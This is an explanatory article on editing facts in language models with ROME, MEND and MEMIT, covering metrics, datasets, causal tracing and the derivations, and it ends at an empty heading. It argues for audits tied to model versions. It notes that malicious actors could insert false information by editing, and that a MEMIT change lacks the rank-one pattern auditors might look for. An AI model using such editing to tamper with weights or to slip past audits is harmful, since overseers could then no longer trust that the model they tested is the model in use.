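# Model editing with ROME, MEND and MEMIT, and why edited models need audits tied to versions

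## What is model editing, and how is its success measured?

Model editing means changing a chosen piece of a trained model's behaviour, usually one fact, by making a small, targeted change to its weights. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine how a language model responds to text. The three best-known editing methods are MEND (2021), ROME (2022) and MEMIT (2022). Each computes new values for a few of the model's weight matrices and leaves the rest unchanged, without retraining the model.

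People usually edit a model because a fact it learned has gone out of date. Andy Burnham became prime minister of the United Kingdom on 20 July 2026, according to his government biography (*The Rt Hon Andy Burnham MP*, 2026), and the official transcript of *Keir Starmer's final speech as Prime Minister* (2026) has the same date. A language model trained on text from before that summer, and answering from its weights alone, will probably still name Starmer. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021), which introduced MEND, gives the earlier example of a model trained in 2019 that might rate Theresa May as a more likely prime minister than Boris Johnson. Other edits correct facts that a model never had right. In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021), a question-answering model gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia. After one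 edit, it answered "Windhoek", even when the question was reworded, and its answers about other facts stayed the same.

De Cao and colleagues also defined the task formally. A model $f$ with weights $\theta$ produces the answer $y$ for an input $x$, and someone wants the answer $a$ instead. An edit is a new set of weights $\theta'$ with which the model answers $a$ to $x$, and to other wordings of $x$, while all its other predictions stay unchanged. Nobody can run a language model on every possible input, so in practice researchers check only a finite sample of the other predictions.

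### Where an edit acts

Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights used in many editing experiments, has 48 layers. A token's vector after a given layer is called the token's hidden state at that layer.

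Each layer adds two contributions to the hidden state. The first comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector at "Needle" can reflect the "Space" before it. The second comes from the MLP layer (also called the feed-forward layer), which processes each token separately. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the ROME paper, write this for token $i$ and layer $l$ as

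$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $a$ the contribution of attention and $m$ that of the MLP layer. The MLP layer consists of two weight matrices with a simple non-linear function between them. ROME and MEMIT write their changes into the second matrix. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

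Later layers work from the running sum of earlier layers' outputs, so changing one matrix affects the computation in every layer above it. The same matrix also processes every token of every text, including texts unrelated to the edited fact. An editing method therefore has to find a change that has a large effect for one subject and almost none for everything else.

Most editing research uses fact triples, which consist of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Space Needle, is in, Seattle). The prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of" supplies the subject and the relation, and the probability that the model gives to "Seattle" shows whether it recalls the object. An edit request keeps the subject and the relation but names a new object. Triples are convenient, but Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in the MEMIT paper, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*,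 that their work on them does not cover spatial reasoning or mathematical and procedural knowledge.

### Alternatives to editing

A developer can fix a wrong answer in several other ways. Full retraining on corrected data is the most thorough, but it repeats all the computation needed to build the model. A lookup table that overrules the model on known problem questions takes almost no computation. Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) objected in *Editable Neural Networks* that such a table fails as soon as a user rewords the question.

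Fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the model on new examples, is the method most similar to editing, since it also alters the weights. With a single example, it tends to overfit. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the model then fails to give the new answer when the question is reworded, and its answers to unrelated questions change. Mixing in the original training data protects the unrelated answers better, but the developer needs permanent access to that data, and in their experiments the new answer still did not carry over well to reworded questions.

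Retrieval supplies relevant documents along with the question and leaves the model's weights unchanged. This is often the simpler way to update a fact like the prime minister's name, and De Cao and colleagues conceded in 2021 that models answering from memory alone could not match those that retrieve. But the old fact remains in the weights and can resurface when the retrieved text is missing or wrong. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) distinguishes editing, which updates a particular fact and tries to preserve the rest, from unlearning, which erases information linked to a dataset, usually for legal, ethical or safety reasons.

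### Origins

Model editing took shape as a field around 2020, according to a progress report by Yao, Chen and colleagues. Sinitsin and colleagues posed the problem for neural networks in general and tested their solution on image classification and machine translation. They showed why the problem is hard by using ordinary gradient descent to make a small image classifier, with a test error of 6.3%, give one image a new label. That single edit changed the error over the whole test set by 3.8 percentage points on average. They cut this change to 0.86 points by choosing a better update rule, restricting it to part of the network, and training the network from the start so that later corrections would do little harm. Few people can train a large language model specially for this purpose, and the methods of 2021 did not require it. KnowledgeEditor, by De Cao and colleagues, used a hypernetwork,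 a second network trained to output weight changes for the first. MEND made the same idea workable for models with more than 10 billion weights. ROME, introduced in 2022, instead locates where a model recalls a fact and then calculates a change there. MEMIT extended that approach later that year to thousands of facts at once.

### Four measures of success

In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues distinguish four properties of a good edit. They use the example of editing a deliberately false fact into a model, that Michael Jordan plays baseball.

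| Measure | Test after the edit | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" should lead to "baseball" | Reliability, success rate |
| Generalisation | "What is Michael Jordan's sport?" should also lead to "baseball" | Generality, equivalence accuracy |
| Specificity | "What sport does Kobe Bryant play?" should still lead to "basketball" | Locality, retain accuracy |
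| Fluency | Longer passages should read as normal text, not "baseball baseball baseball" | Generation entropy |

The names of these measures vary between papers, and some have changed meaning. Mitchell and colleagues call an edit reliable when the model gives the new answer to the edited question, and most later work follows them. For De Cao and colleagues, "reliability" also required that the rest of the model's knowledge stay intact.

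The scoring varies too, and this affects what a percentage means. Under the strict rule, an edit counts as effective only if the new object is the model's single most probable answer. Under the lenient rule, the new object merely has to beat the old one:

$$\mathbb{P}[\text{baseball}] > \mathbb{P}[\text{basketball}]$$

A model that gave baseball a probability of 3%, basketball 2% and golf 40% would pass the lenient test and fail the strict one. The ROME and MEMIT papers apply the strict test to one of their two main datasets and the lenient test to the other, so their efficacy figures for the two datasets are not comparable.

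Specificity has a similar complication. One can compare the edited model with the truth, or with its own earlier answers. Meng and colleagues compare it with the truth. In their test on zsRE, a dataset of factual questions, the unedited model GPT-J (6 billion weights) scored only 27.0% on specificity, because it got most of the unrelated questions wrong to begin with. A score near 27% after editing therefore gives no sign of damage. *ROSE* (2026), a recent paper on editing models that handle images as well as text, counts instead how often the answer is the same before and after the edit. Mitchell and colleagues go further and compare the full probability distributions:

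$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta_e}(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ runs over unrelated inputs, $\theta$ and $\theta_e$ are the weights before and after the edit, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. This version detects changes in the model's probabilities even when its top answer stays the same.

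The ROME and MEMIT papers measure fluency by the entropy, or variety, of the two-word and three-word sequences in the generated text. A passage that repeats one word has only one sequence of each length, so its entropy is zero. Ordinary text from GPT-J scores about 622 on the papers' scale.

None of these numbers means much alone. In the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on one false fact at a time. Efficacy was 100% and generalisation 96.6%, but specificity fell from 83.0% to 10.3% because the new answer had spread to nearly all the similar subjects that should have kept the old one. Fluency dropped from 622 to 388. The unedited model has the opposite profile, with specificity at 83.0% and efficacy at 16.3%, which is above zero because the model already rated the false answer as more likely in some cases. The paper therefore combines efficacy, generalisation and specificity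 in a harmonic mean, which stays low if any of the three is low. The fine-tuned model scores 25.5, compared with 69 under a plain average, and the unedited model scores 23.6.

Researchers still use these measures. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) tests an edit about the president of Mexico by asking who holds the office, then who "currently leads Mexico", then questions on unrelated matters. The main addition is a check of general ability. *SCAN* (2026), for instance, also runs edited models on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, to see whether editing has weakened their knowledge and reasoning.

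### The two standard datasets

The older dataset is zsRE, short for zero-shot relation extraction. Levy, Seo and colleagues built it for another task, extracting facts from text, and turned each relation into ordinary questions (*Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, 2017). De Cao and colleagues adopted it for editing four years later. A typical record contains a question about the year the Panzer 58 entered service, the true answer (1958), a rewording of the question, and an unrelated question about the end of the Wave Hill walk-off. Mitchell and colleagues added the unrelated questions by drawing them at random from the dataset. This makes them a weak test of damage, because an edit is most likely to change answers about similar subjects by mistake.

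Testing an edit with a true answer is also difficult because the model may have been close to giving that answer anyway. To avoid this, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact for the ROME paper. It holds 21,919 records, each with a deliberately false fact that tends to have a low probability before the edit. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. Its two rephrased prompts test generalisation. Ten more ask about neighbouring subjects, which are other organisations that really are based in Ankara, such as the Turkish Historical Society and the airline AnadoluJet. Meng and colleagues chose these neighbours because their internal representations lie close to that of the edited subject, so a careless edit should affect them first. The record also contains openings for longer passages, including one about the restaurants around the university's headquarters.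 A model that has absorbed the edit should continue with restaurants in Glasgow, though the prompt does not ask where the university is.

Both datasets consist mainly of short, direct questions about single facts, a limit that Yao and colleagues stress. An editing method can score well on them and still fail in more demanding uses.

### Versions and audits

An edit produces a new version of a model. A version is one exact set of weights, plus the settings and prompts an operator uses to serve it. An audit is a documented test of a model against a stated standard, carried out by someone accountable for the result.

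Model editing matters to auditors because an audit tests one version of a model, and an edit replaces that version with another. In 2021, De Cao and colleagues wanted an edited model to keep all its other predictions, and even the probabilities behind them, because a company may have "extensively analyzed and tested" those predictions before putting the model to use. Specificity measures whether other predictions stay the same, but only for the prompts in the sample. The ten neighbouring prompts for Gazi University all concern the headquarters of organisations in Ankara. None of them tests whether the edited model still refuses a dangerous request, which is the kind of behaviour a safety audit would have examined. Meng and colleagues also warn that a malicious actor could use the same methods to insert false or damaging information into a model.

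## How does ROME find and rewrite a single fact?

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes one fact by altering one weight matrix in one layer. Meng and colleagues first used a technique they named causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They then derived a formula for altering a matrix at that place so that the same subject leads to a new answer. Editing there also tested the tracing result, because if a fact is stored where tracing finds it, a small change there should replace that fact and leave others alone.

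### Causal tracing

Causal tracing damages the model's information about the subject of a prompt, then restores one internal state at a time to show which states bring back the answer. Tracing a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", with the answer "Seattle", takes three kinds of run.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The researchers record the hidden state of every token at every layer.
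2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise is three times as large as the normal spread of token vectors, so the model can no longer tell reliably what the subject is, and "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. In the corrupted run with restoration, they add the noise again, but at one token and one layer they overwrite the hidden state with its value from the clean run. All later computation continues from there without further interference.

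Write $\mathbb{P}[o]$ for the probability of the correct answer in the clean run and $\mathbb{P}_*[o]$ for its probability in the corrupted run. The total effect of the noise, and the indirect effect of one hidden state $h_i^{(l)}$, are then

$$\text{TE} = \mathbb{P}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o], \qquad \text{IE} = \mathbb{P}_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]$$

Repeating the third run for every combination of token and layer gives a map of the states that matter for the answer.

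Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL already completed correctly, using ten fresh noise samples for each. The correct answer's average probability fell from 27.0% in the clean run to about 8.5% in the corrupted run, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

Restoring hidden states in two places recovered much of this loss. The first was the last layers at the end of the prompt, as expected, since the model computes its prediction from the final token's state. The second was the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. Restoring only the layer 15 state at that token recovered 8.7 points on average, almost half of the total effect, even though several words of the prompt come after it.

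A hidden state is a running sum, so this result doesn't show which component added the information. The researchers therefore restored only the contributions of MLP layers, and then only those of attention. Restoring a single layer's contribution had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention only 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more. The 6.6 points came from restoring ten layers together, so they are not evidence that any single MLP layer holds a fact.

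A further experiment restored a clean hidden state at the subject token but held the MLP contributions at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring a low layer then no longer helped, but restoring a higher layer helped about as much as before. The information in the low layers apparently has to pass through the middle MLP layers to be useful. The same experiment with attention did not show this pattern.

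Traces of GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX looked similar, though attention in the first layers seemed to matter more. Individual facts can differ from the average pattern. When GPT-2 XL predicts where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the decisive token is "Mitsubishi", not the last token of the name, "Electric".

Meng and colleagues hypothesised from these traces that middle MLP layers take in an encoding of the subject and output properties the model has memorised about it, and that attention in higher layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also made the bolder conjecture that any one of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. ROME relies on this conjecture because it writes the whole change into one layer.

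### The MLP layer as a key-value memory

In the ROME paper, the vector $k$ that enters an MLP layer's second matrix, $W$, is the key and the vector $Wk$ that comes out is the value. In GPT-2 XL a key has 6,400 entries and a value 1,600. (Attention has its own "keys" and "values", which are unrelated.)

*KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with an older reading of the same layer, in which each neuron is a separate memory slot, with its incoming weights as the key and its outgoing weights as the value. In ROME's reading, the key is the whole pattern of activity across the neurons. $W$ assigns a value to every possible key, so there are no separate slots to choose from, and an edit to $W$ can affect subjects that nobody intended to change.

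A matrix can store many key-value pairs at once, an idea that goes back to work on associative memory in 1972. Suppose that the columns of a matrix $K$ are the keys and the columns of $V$ are the values that belong to them. With more keys than dimensions, there is usually no matrix that reproduces every value exactly. The best compromise is the $W$ that makes the total squared error $\|WK - V\|^2$ as small as possible, and it satisfies

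$$W K K^T = V K^T$$

The derivation of ROME assumes that the trained matrix already minimizes the squared error for the facts it holds, although GPT-2 XL was not trained on that objective. ROME then solves for the matrix $\hat{W}$ that keeps this error as small as possible while mapping one new key exactly to one new value.

### The three steps of an edit

Suppose the edit is to move the Space Needle to Paris. The first step is to find the key $k_*$ that stands for the Space Needle. The researchers run text that ends in the subject's name through the model and read off the key at the name's last token, in the layer they want to edit (layer 18 in GPT-2 XL). The key depends somewhat on the words that come before the name. They therefore put short random texts $x_j$, written by the model itself, in front of the name and average the resulting keys:

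$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Here $s$ is the subject. The paper mentions 50 such prefixes in its main text and 20 in its implementation notes. Without prefixes, ROME's combined score on CounterFact fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

The second step is to find a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". Nobody knows in advance what such a vector looks like, so the researchers search for it by gradient descent. They replace the MLP layer's output at the last subject token with a trial vector $z$, leave all weights as they are, and adjust $z$ for at most 20 steps to reduce

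$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log \mathbb{P}_{z}\left[o^* \mid x_j + p\right] \; + \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\mathbb{P}_{z}[\,\cdot \mid p'] \,\|\, \mathbb{P}[\,\cdot \mid p']\right)$$

The first term is small when the model gives the new object $o^*$ a high probability after the prompt $p$, whatever prefix comes before the prompt. The second term, which the paper also multiplies by a constant, is a penalty that grows as the model's continuations of the prompt $p'$, "Space Needle is a", move away from those of the unedited model.

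The penalty counters what Meng and colleagues call "essence drift", in which editing one property of a subject also changes what kind of thing the model describes it as. When they used constrained fine-tuning, which limits how much each weight can change, to edit GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model generated text about the island's "campus". ROME's penalty reduces this drift but does not eliminate it. After a ROME edit naming Microsoft as the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, one generated passage connected the game with Microsoft Office.

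The third step writes the pair into the matrix. The problem is to minimise $\|\hat{W}K - V\|^2$ subject to $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$. The standard method for a constraint of this kind (a Lagrange multiplier, here the vector $\Lambda$) gives

$$\hat{W}KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$$

Subtracting the equation for the old matrix removes $VK^T$. With $C = KK^T$, what remains is $(\hat{W} - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^T$, and therefore

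$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T$$

The constraint fixes $\Lambda$. Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ and setting the result equal to $v_*$ gives

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The numerator is the difference between the value the model should produce and the one it produces now. The matrix $C$ records how strongly each direction occurs among the model's keys, and which directions occur together. The original keys $K$ are unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from 100,000 keys collected by running Wikipedia articles through the model. They do this once per model and layer. A complete edit of GPT-2 XL then takes about two seconds on one graphics processor.

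The change is a rank-one matrix, the product of a column vector and a row vector. All its rows are multiples of the same vector, and an auditor can look for this pattern in the weights.

### A worked example

A case with two dimensions shows what the formula does to other keys. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad C = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad k_* = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad v_* = \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

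The model currently returns $(1, 1)$ for the key $(1, 1)$ and should return $(3, 1)$. The 4 in $C$ means that the first direction is common in ordinary text, and the 1 means that the second is rarer.

First, $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25,\ 1)$, and its product with $k_*$ is $0.25 + 1 = 1.25$. The missing part of the value is $(3,1) - (1,1) = (2, 0)$. Dividing gives $\Lambda = (1.6,\ 0)$, and the new matrix is

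$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1.6\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.25&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.4&1.6\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The edited key now gives exactly $(3, 1)$. The output for the key $(1, 0)$ has moved by 0.4, from $(1, 0)$ to $(1.4, 0)$, and the output for $(0, 1)$ by 1.6, from $(0, 1)$ to $(1.6, 1)$. Only keys at right angles to $C^{-1}k_*$, such as $(4, -1)$, keep the same output. The outputs for all other keys shift in proportion to the key's overlap with $C^{-1}k_*$, and the output for the rare direction shifts most.

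A simpler update that ignored $C$ would move both outputs by 1. Weighted by how common each direction is, the total squared disturbance from that update would be $4 \times 1^2 + 1 \times 1^2 = 5$. ROME's is $4 \times 0.4^2 + 1 \times 1.6^2 = 3.2$, the lowest possible for this edit. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) proves in general that, among rank-one changes that send $k_*$ to $v_*$, ROME's adds the least variance to the layer's output.

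That guarantee covers text that resembles the sample behind $C$. A user whose prompts often produce keys in directions that are rare in Wikipedia would see more disturbance than the average suggests. The guarantee also covers only one layer's output, and later layers can amplify or reduce a small shift there.

### Results on CounterFact

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 CounterFact records with GPT-2 XL and 2,000 with GPT-J, applying each edit separately to the original model. They scored efficacy and generalisation by the lenient rule. Specificity is the share of neighbouring subjects for which the model still gives the true answer a higher probability than the new one.

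| Model and method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
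| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

Every method made the model repeat the new fact, but only ROME also scored high on both rephrasings and neighbours. ROME had this lead only on CounterFact. On zsRE, a version of MEND that the researchers had trained on that dataset handled rephrased questions better.

ROME had a small effect on neighbours, lowering specificity by 2.7 points in GPT-2 XL and 4.1 in GPT-J. This measure counts only cases where the new answer overtakes the true one. The average margin between the two probabilities also shrank, from 7.3 to 5.2 points in GPT-J, so edits weakened some answers without overturning them.

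The generated passages illustrate these scores. After an edit stating that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as collaborating with a fellow physician. It still described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as working in astronomy, as it had before the edit. After the edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, the model placed Loch Lomond near the island. The edit request had not mentioned the lake, so the model had combined the new fact with older knowledge.

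Fifteen volunteers compared such passages for 50 edits. In judging which text was more consistent with the new fact, they were 1.8 times as likely to choose ROME's as the one from constrained fine-tuning. They also judged ROME's text somewhat less fluent, a difference that did not appear in the automatic fluency scores (621.9 for ROME and 621.4 for constrained fine-tuning).

Meng and colleagues present ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge and do not recommend it for maintaining a model in use. It edits one fact at a time, and many ROME edits in succession can ruin a model. An edit also works in only one direction. Changing the model's output about the Space Needle doesn't change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so changing both takes two edits. An edited model also produces details related to the new fact that are often wrong.

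### Does tracing show where to edit?

The ROME paper presents its editing results as confirmation of the tracing. The researchers tried edits at many layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL, and the edits generalised best at the last subject token around layer 18, close to where tracing found the strongest MLP effects. When they instead edited attention weights at layer 33 to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model completed the edited sentence as intended but still described the tower as a symbol of France.

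These comparisons use averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) examined whether the match holds for individual facts. Tracing in GPT-J places many facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, an edit should work better at a layer where that fact's trace is strong.

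They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each one they measured the tracing effect at every layer, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, and then ran ROME separately at nine different layers. Their measure of success was the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest rise possible:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(o^*) - p_{\text{before}}(o^*)}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(o^*)}$$

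At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so edits tended to work slightly worse where the tracing effect was stronger. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. In a regression, the edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These figures look more dramatic than they are because ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation within a layer for tracing to predict. Rephrased prompts are a better test because edits succeed less evenly on them. On those prompts, the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variation and tracing added only 2.4 percentage points, so the objection still holds.

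Hase and colleagues also looked for a version of the task in which tracing would help. They tried erasing a fact, strengthening it, replacing it with the answer the model gives under noise, and making the model give the correct answer when the subject is noisy. The last task closely copies causal tracing. Even so, across all tasks and four editing methods, tracing added at most 3.2 points to the variation explained. Results were similar for GPT-2 XL, for zsRE, and for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers.

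They credited tracing with drawing attention to the last subject token, where ROME works best on average. In their view, tracing shows where information about a fact appears as the model runs, which is a different question from where a change would best alter the answer. They suggested a possible explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They limited their claim to short factual prompts in English and to models of up to 6 billion weights.

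### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* offers a mechanism by which a rank-one edit can add a new fact at a layer that had no part in recalling the old one. An MLP key has more dimensions than the value it produces, so many directions in the key have no effect on the second matrix's output. The key still varies by subject along some of these directions, because information about the subject passes through every layer in the running sum. A rank-one edit can connect such a direction to an output that later layers use, so that the edited layer supplies the new fact.

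The paper tests this on GPT-2 XL by matching each ROME edit with an intervention on a single direction in the key. Between layers 20 and 35, the edit and the intervention had nearly the same effect. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the original matrix's output, the intervention's success fell below 0.001, out of a maximum of 1. On this account, a successful ROME edit does change the model, but it is poor evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made.

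Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reached a similar conclusion for a different behaviour. They tested a 7-billion-weight model on questions that invite common misconceptions. An earlier method had identified 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) as the location of truthfulness. The best possible edits to those heads improved the model's answers about as much as fine-tuning did. But so did the best edits to 16 randomly chosen heads, and 5 of 24 randomly chosen heads were enough by themselves. The experiment involved neither ROME nor stored facts, but it weakens any argument that uses a successful edit as evidence of location.

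Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, defend localisation but reject causal tracing as the method. They argue that tracing tends to pick components that extract a fact and put it into words, because it measures effects on the final answer. They looked instead for the MLP layers that retrieve the fact. For a dataset of athletes and their sports, they trained simple classifiers to predict the sport from the hidden states, and chose the layers where accuracy rose rapidly. They then fine-tuned only those layers in three models of 7 to 9 billion weights.

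For edits to selected athletes, models edited at the retrieval layers gave the new sport in multiple-choice questions more often than models edited elsewhere, with an advantage of more than 40%. The old facts were also harder to recover. When the researchers retrained the edited models on half of the original facts, up to 63% of the other half returned in models edited according to causal tracing, compared with about 20% in those edited at the retrieval layers. The advantage was slight when the task was to edit every athlete in one sport. Because all the edits used fine-tuning, the experiment does not show whether ROME would also benefit from editing those layers. It does show that testing only the edited prompt is a weak way to determine where to edit, because edits in several places can change that one answer, but fewer of them hold in other formats.

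### Are facts localised at all?

More recent evidence points to broad regions whose boundaries depend on the model and the wording. Benz and colleagues traced rewordings of the same fact in GPT-2 XL. The layer with the strongest effect was 12, 16 or 20 for the Eiffel Tower's location, depending on the sentence, and 14 or 18 for the Space Needle's. They tried only a few prompts, to demonstrate their software, but a method that writes into a single layer needs a more consistent location.

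Which layers matter most also depends on the architecture. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) applied causal tracing to 17 models. Early MLP layers had the largest effects in the GPT and LLaMA families, in line with the ROME paper. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention layers mattered more. However, cutting off those attention layers the way the ROME paper did made little difference, and the pattern reappeared only when the researchers blocked the layers' output completely. An editor that writes into MLP layers by default may still work on a Qwen model, but the ROME paper's tracing results are not a reason to expect it.

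Diffusion language models fill in masked words anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in four of them, with an early site at the last subject token, mainly in MLP layers, and a late site in attention. Restoring a single layer also had little effect in these models.

Yuchen Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, measured how such layers combine in LLaDA-8B, on a scale where 1 means full recovery of the answer. No single MLP layer contributed more than about 0.03. MLP layers 1 to 8 together reached 0.78, and adding the first layer's attention raised this to 0.94. They also found that the key mixes the subject with the wording of the relation. A left-to-right model cannot mix the two at the subject token when the relation comes later in the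 sentence. ROME's assumption that the subject alone determines the key therefore does not hold for LLaDA-8B.

Evidence about individual neurons is mixed. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) describes single neurons in early layers that a model uses to retrieve facts about one entity. Suppressing such a neuron stopped the model from recalling facts about that entity, and the same neuron responded to the entity's aliases, misspellings and names in other languages. The study found candidates in all seven models it tested, though the causal tests were weaker in six of them.

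*Darkness Visible* (2026) reports the reverse for neurons that an earlier method labelled "knowledge neurons". The method picked largely the same neurons for nearly all of 20 unrelated prompts, and switching off the top 20 raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 points on average. If those neurons stored the facts, switching them off should have lowered it. Both results can be right, because this one concerns a method of attributing answers to neurons, while the other concerns access to an entity.

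Benz and colleagues also compared an original fact with an edited one inside the same model. They converted the hidden state after each layer into a ranking of possible next words. For the unedited prompt "Elon Musk was born in", the first sign of South Africa appeared among the top ten words at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top word at layer 24. This result covers only one fact in one model, but it fits the view that ROME adds a strong new signal without replacing the old record in place.

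Researchers still use causal tracing to set up their editors. *Moir* (2026), an editing method, traces several models and then edits the run of neighbouring layers with the largest combined effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, tracing placed recall in layers 2 to 8. Hase and colleagues' results count against tracing a particular fact to learn where to edit it. They are compatible with this practice because it uses tracing only to choose one set of layers for all facts, and the choice of layer made a large difference in their experiments.

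## How does MEMIT write thousands of facts at once?

MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) computes the weight changes for thousands of facts together. Like ROME, it treats an MLP layer as a key-value memory, but it allows a small error on each new fact and spreads the change over several layers.

### From an exact constraint to a compromise

ROME's formula stores one new fact exactly. Someone could run it 10,000 times in a row, but each run protects only the associations summarised in the matrix $C$, so later edits can shift the values that earlier edits wrote.

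The alternative is to require $\hat{W}k_i = v_i$ for all the new facts at once. A key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 entries, so at most 6,400 keys can be linearly independent, and 10,000 such constraints will generally have no exact solution. Even below that limit, two similar keys that need very different values force a large change to the matrix. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains MEMIT's design on the grounds that thousands of exact constraints would probably conflict or severely damage the model.

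MEMIT therefore fits the new associations in the same way as the old ones, as closely as possible on the whole. Let the columns of $K_0$ and $V_0$ be the old keys and values, and those of $K_1$ and $V_1$ the new ones. MEMIT looks for the matrix $W_1$ that minimises

$$\|W K_0 - V_0\|^2 + \|W K_1 - V_1\|^2$$

This is the ordinary least-squares problem from the derivation of ROME with extra columns, so its solution satisfies

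$$W_1\left(K_0K_0^T + K_1K_1^T\right) = V_0K_0^T + V_1K_1^T$$

The derivation again assumes that the original matrix $W_0$ was the best fit to the old pairs, which means $W_0K_0K_0^T = V_0K_0^T$. Writing $W_1 = W_0 + \Delta$ and subtracting this equation from the previous one leaves

$$\Delta\left(K_0K_0^T + K_1K_1^T\right) = V_1K_1^T - W_0K_1K_1^T = (V_1 - W_0K_1)K_1^T$$

With $R = V_1 - W_0K_1$ for the gap between the values the matrix should give and those it gives now, and $C_0 = K_0K_0^T$, the result is

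$$\Delta = RK_1^T\left(C_0 + K_1K_1^T\right)^{-1}$$

The term $C_0$ limits changes in directions that the old keys use, and $K_1K_1^T$ accounts for overlap among the new keys. The weight change no longer has rank one and can have full rank with 10,000 facts, so an auditor who looks for the rank-one pattern of a ROME edit will not find it.

As for ROME, Meng and colleagues estimate the average statistics of the old keys from Wikipedia text, but they now scale them by a weight $\lambda$:

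$$C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[kk^T\right]$$

MEMIT uses $\lambda = 15{,}000$ for GPT-J. Because $C_0$ is a sum over old keys, this assumes that the layer already holds 15,000 associations of average strength. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to preserving old associations and less to storing new facts. In the MEMIT paper's tests, specificity and fluency rose steadily with $\lambda$, efficacy and generalisation fell, and the combined score peaked at around 10,000.

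### The worked example with MEMIT's formula

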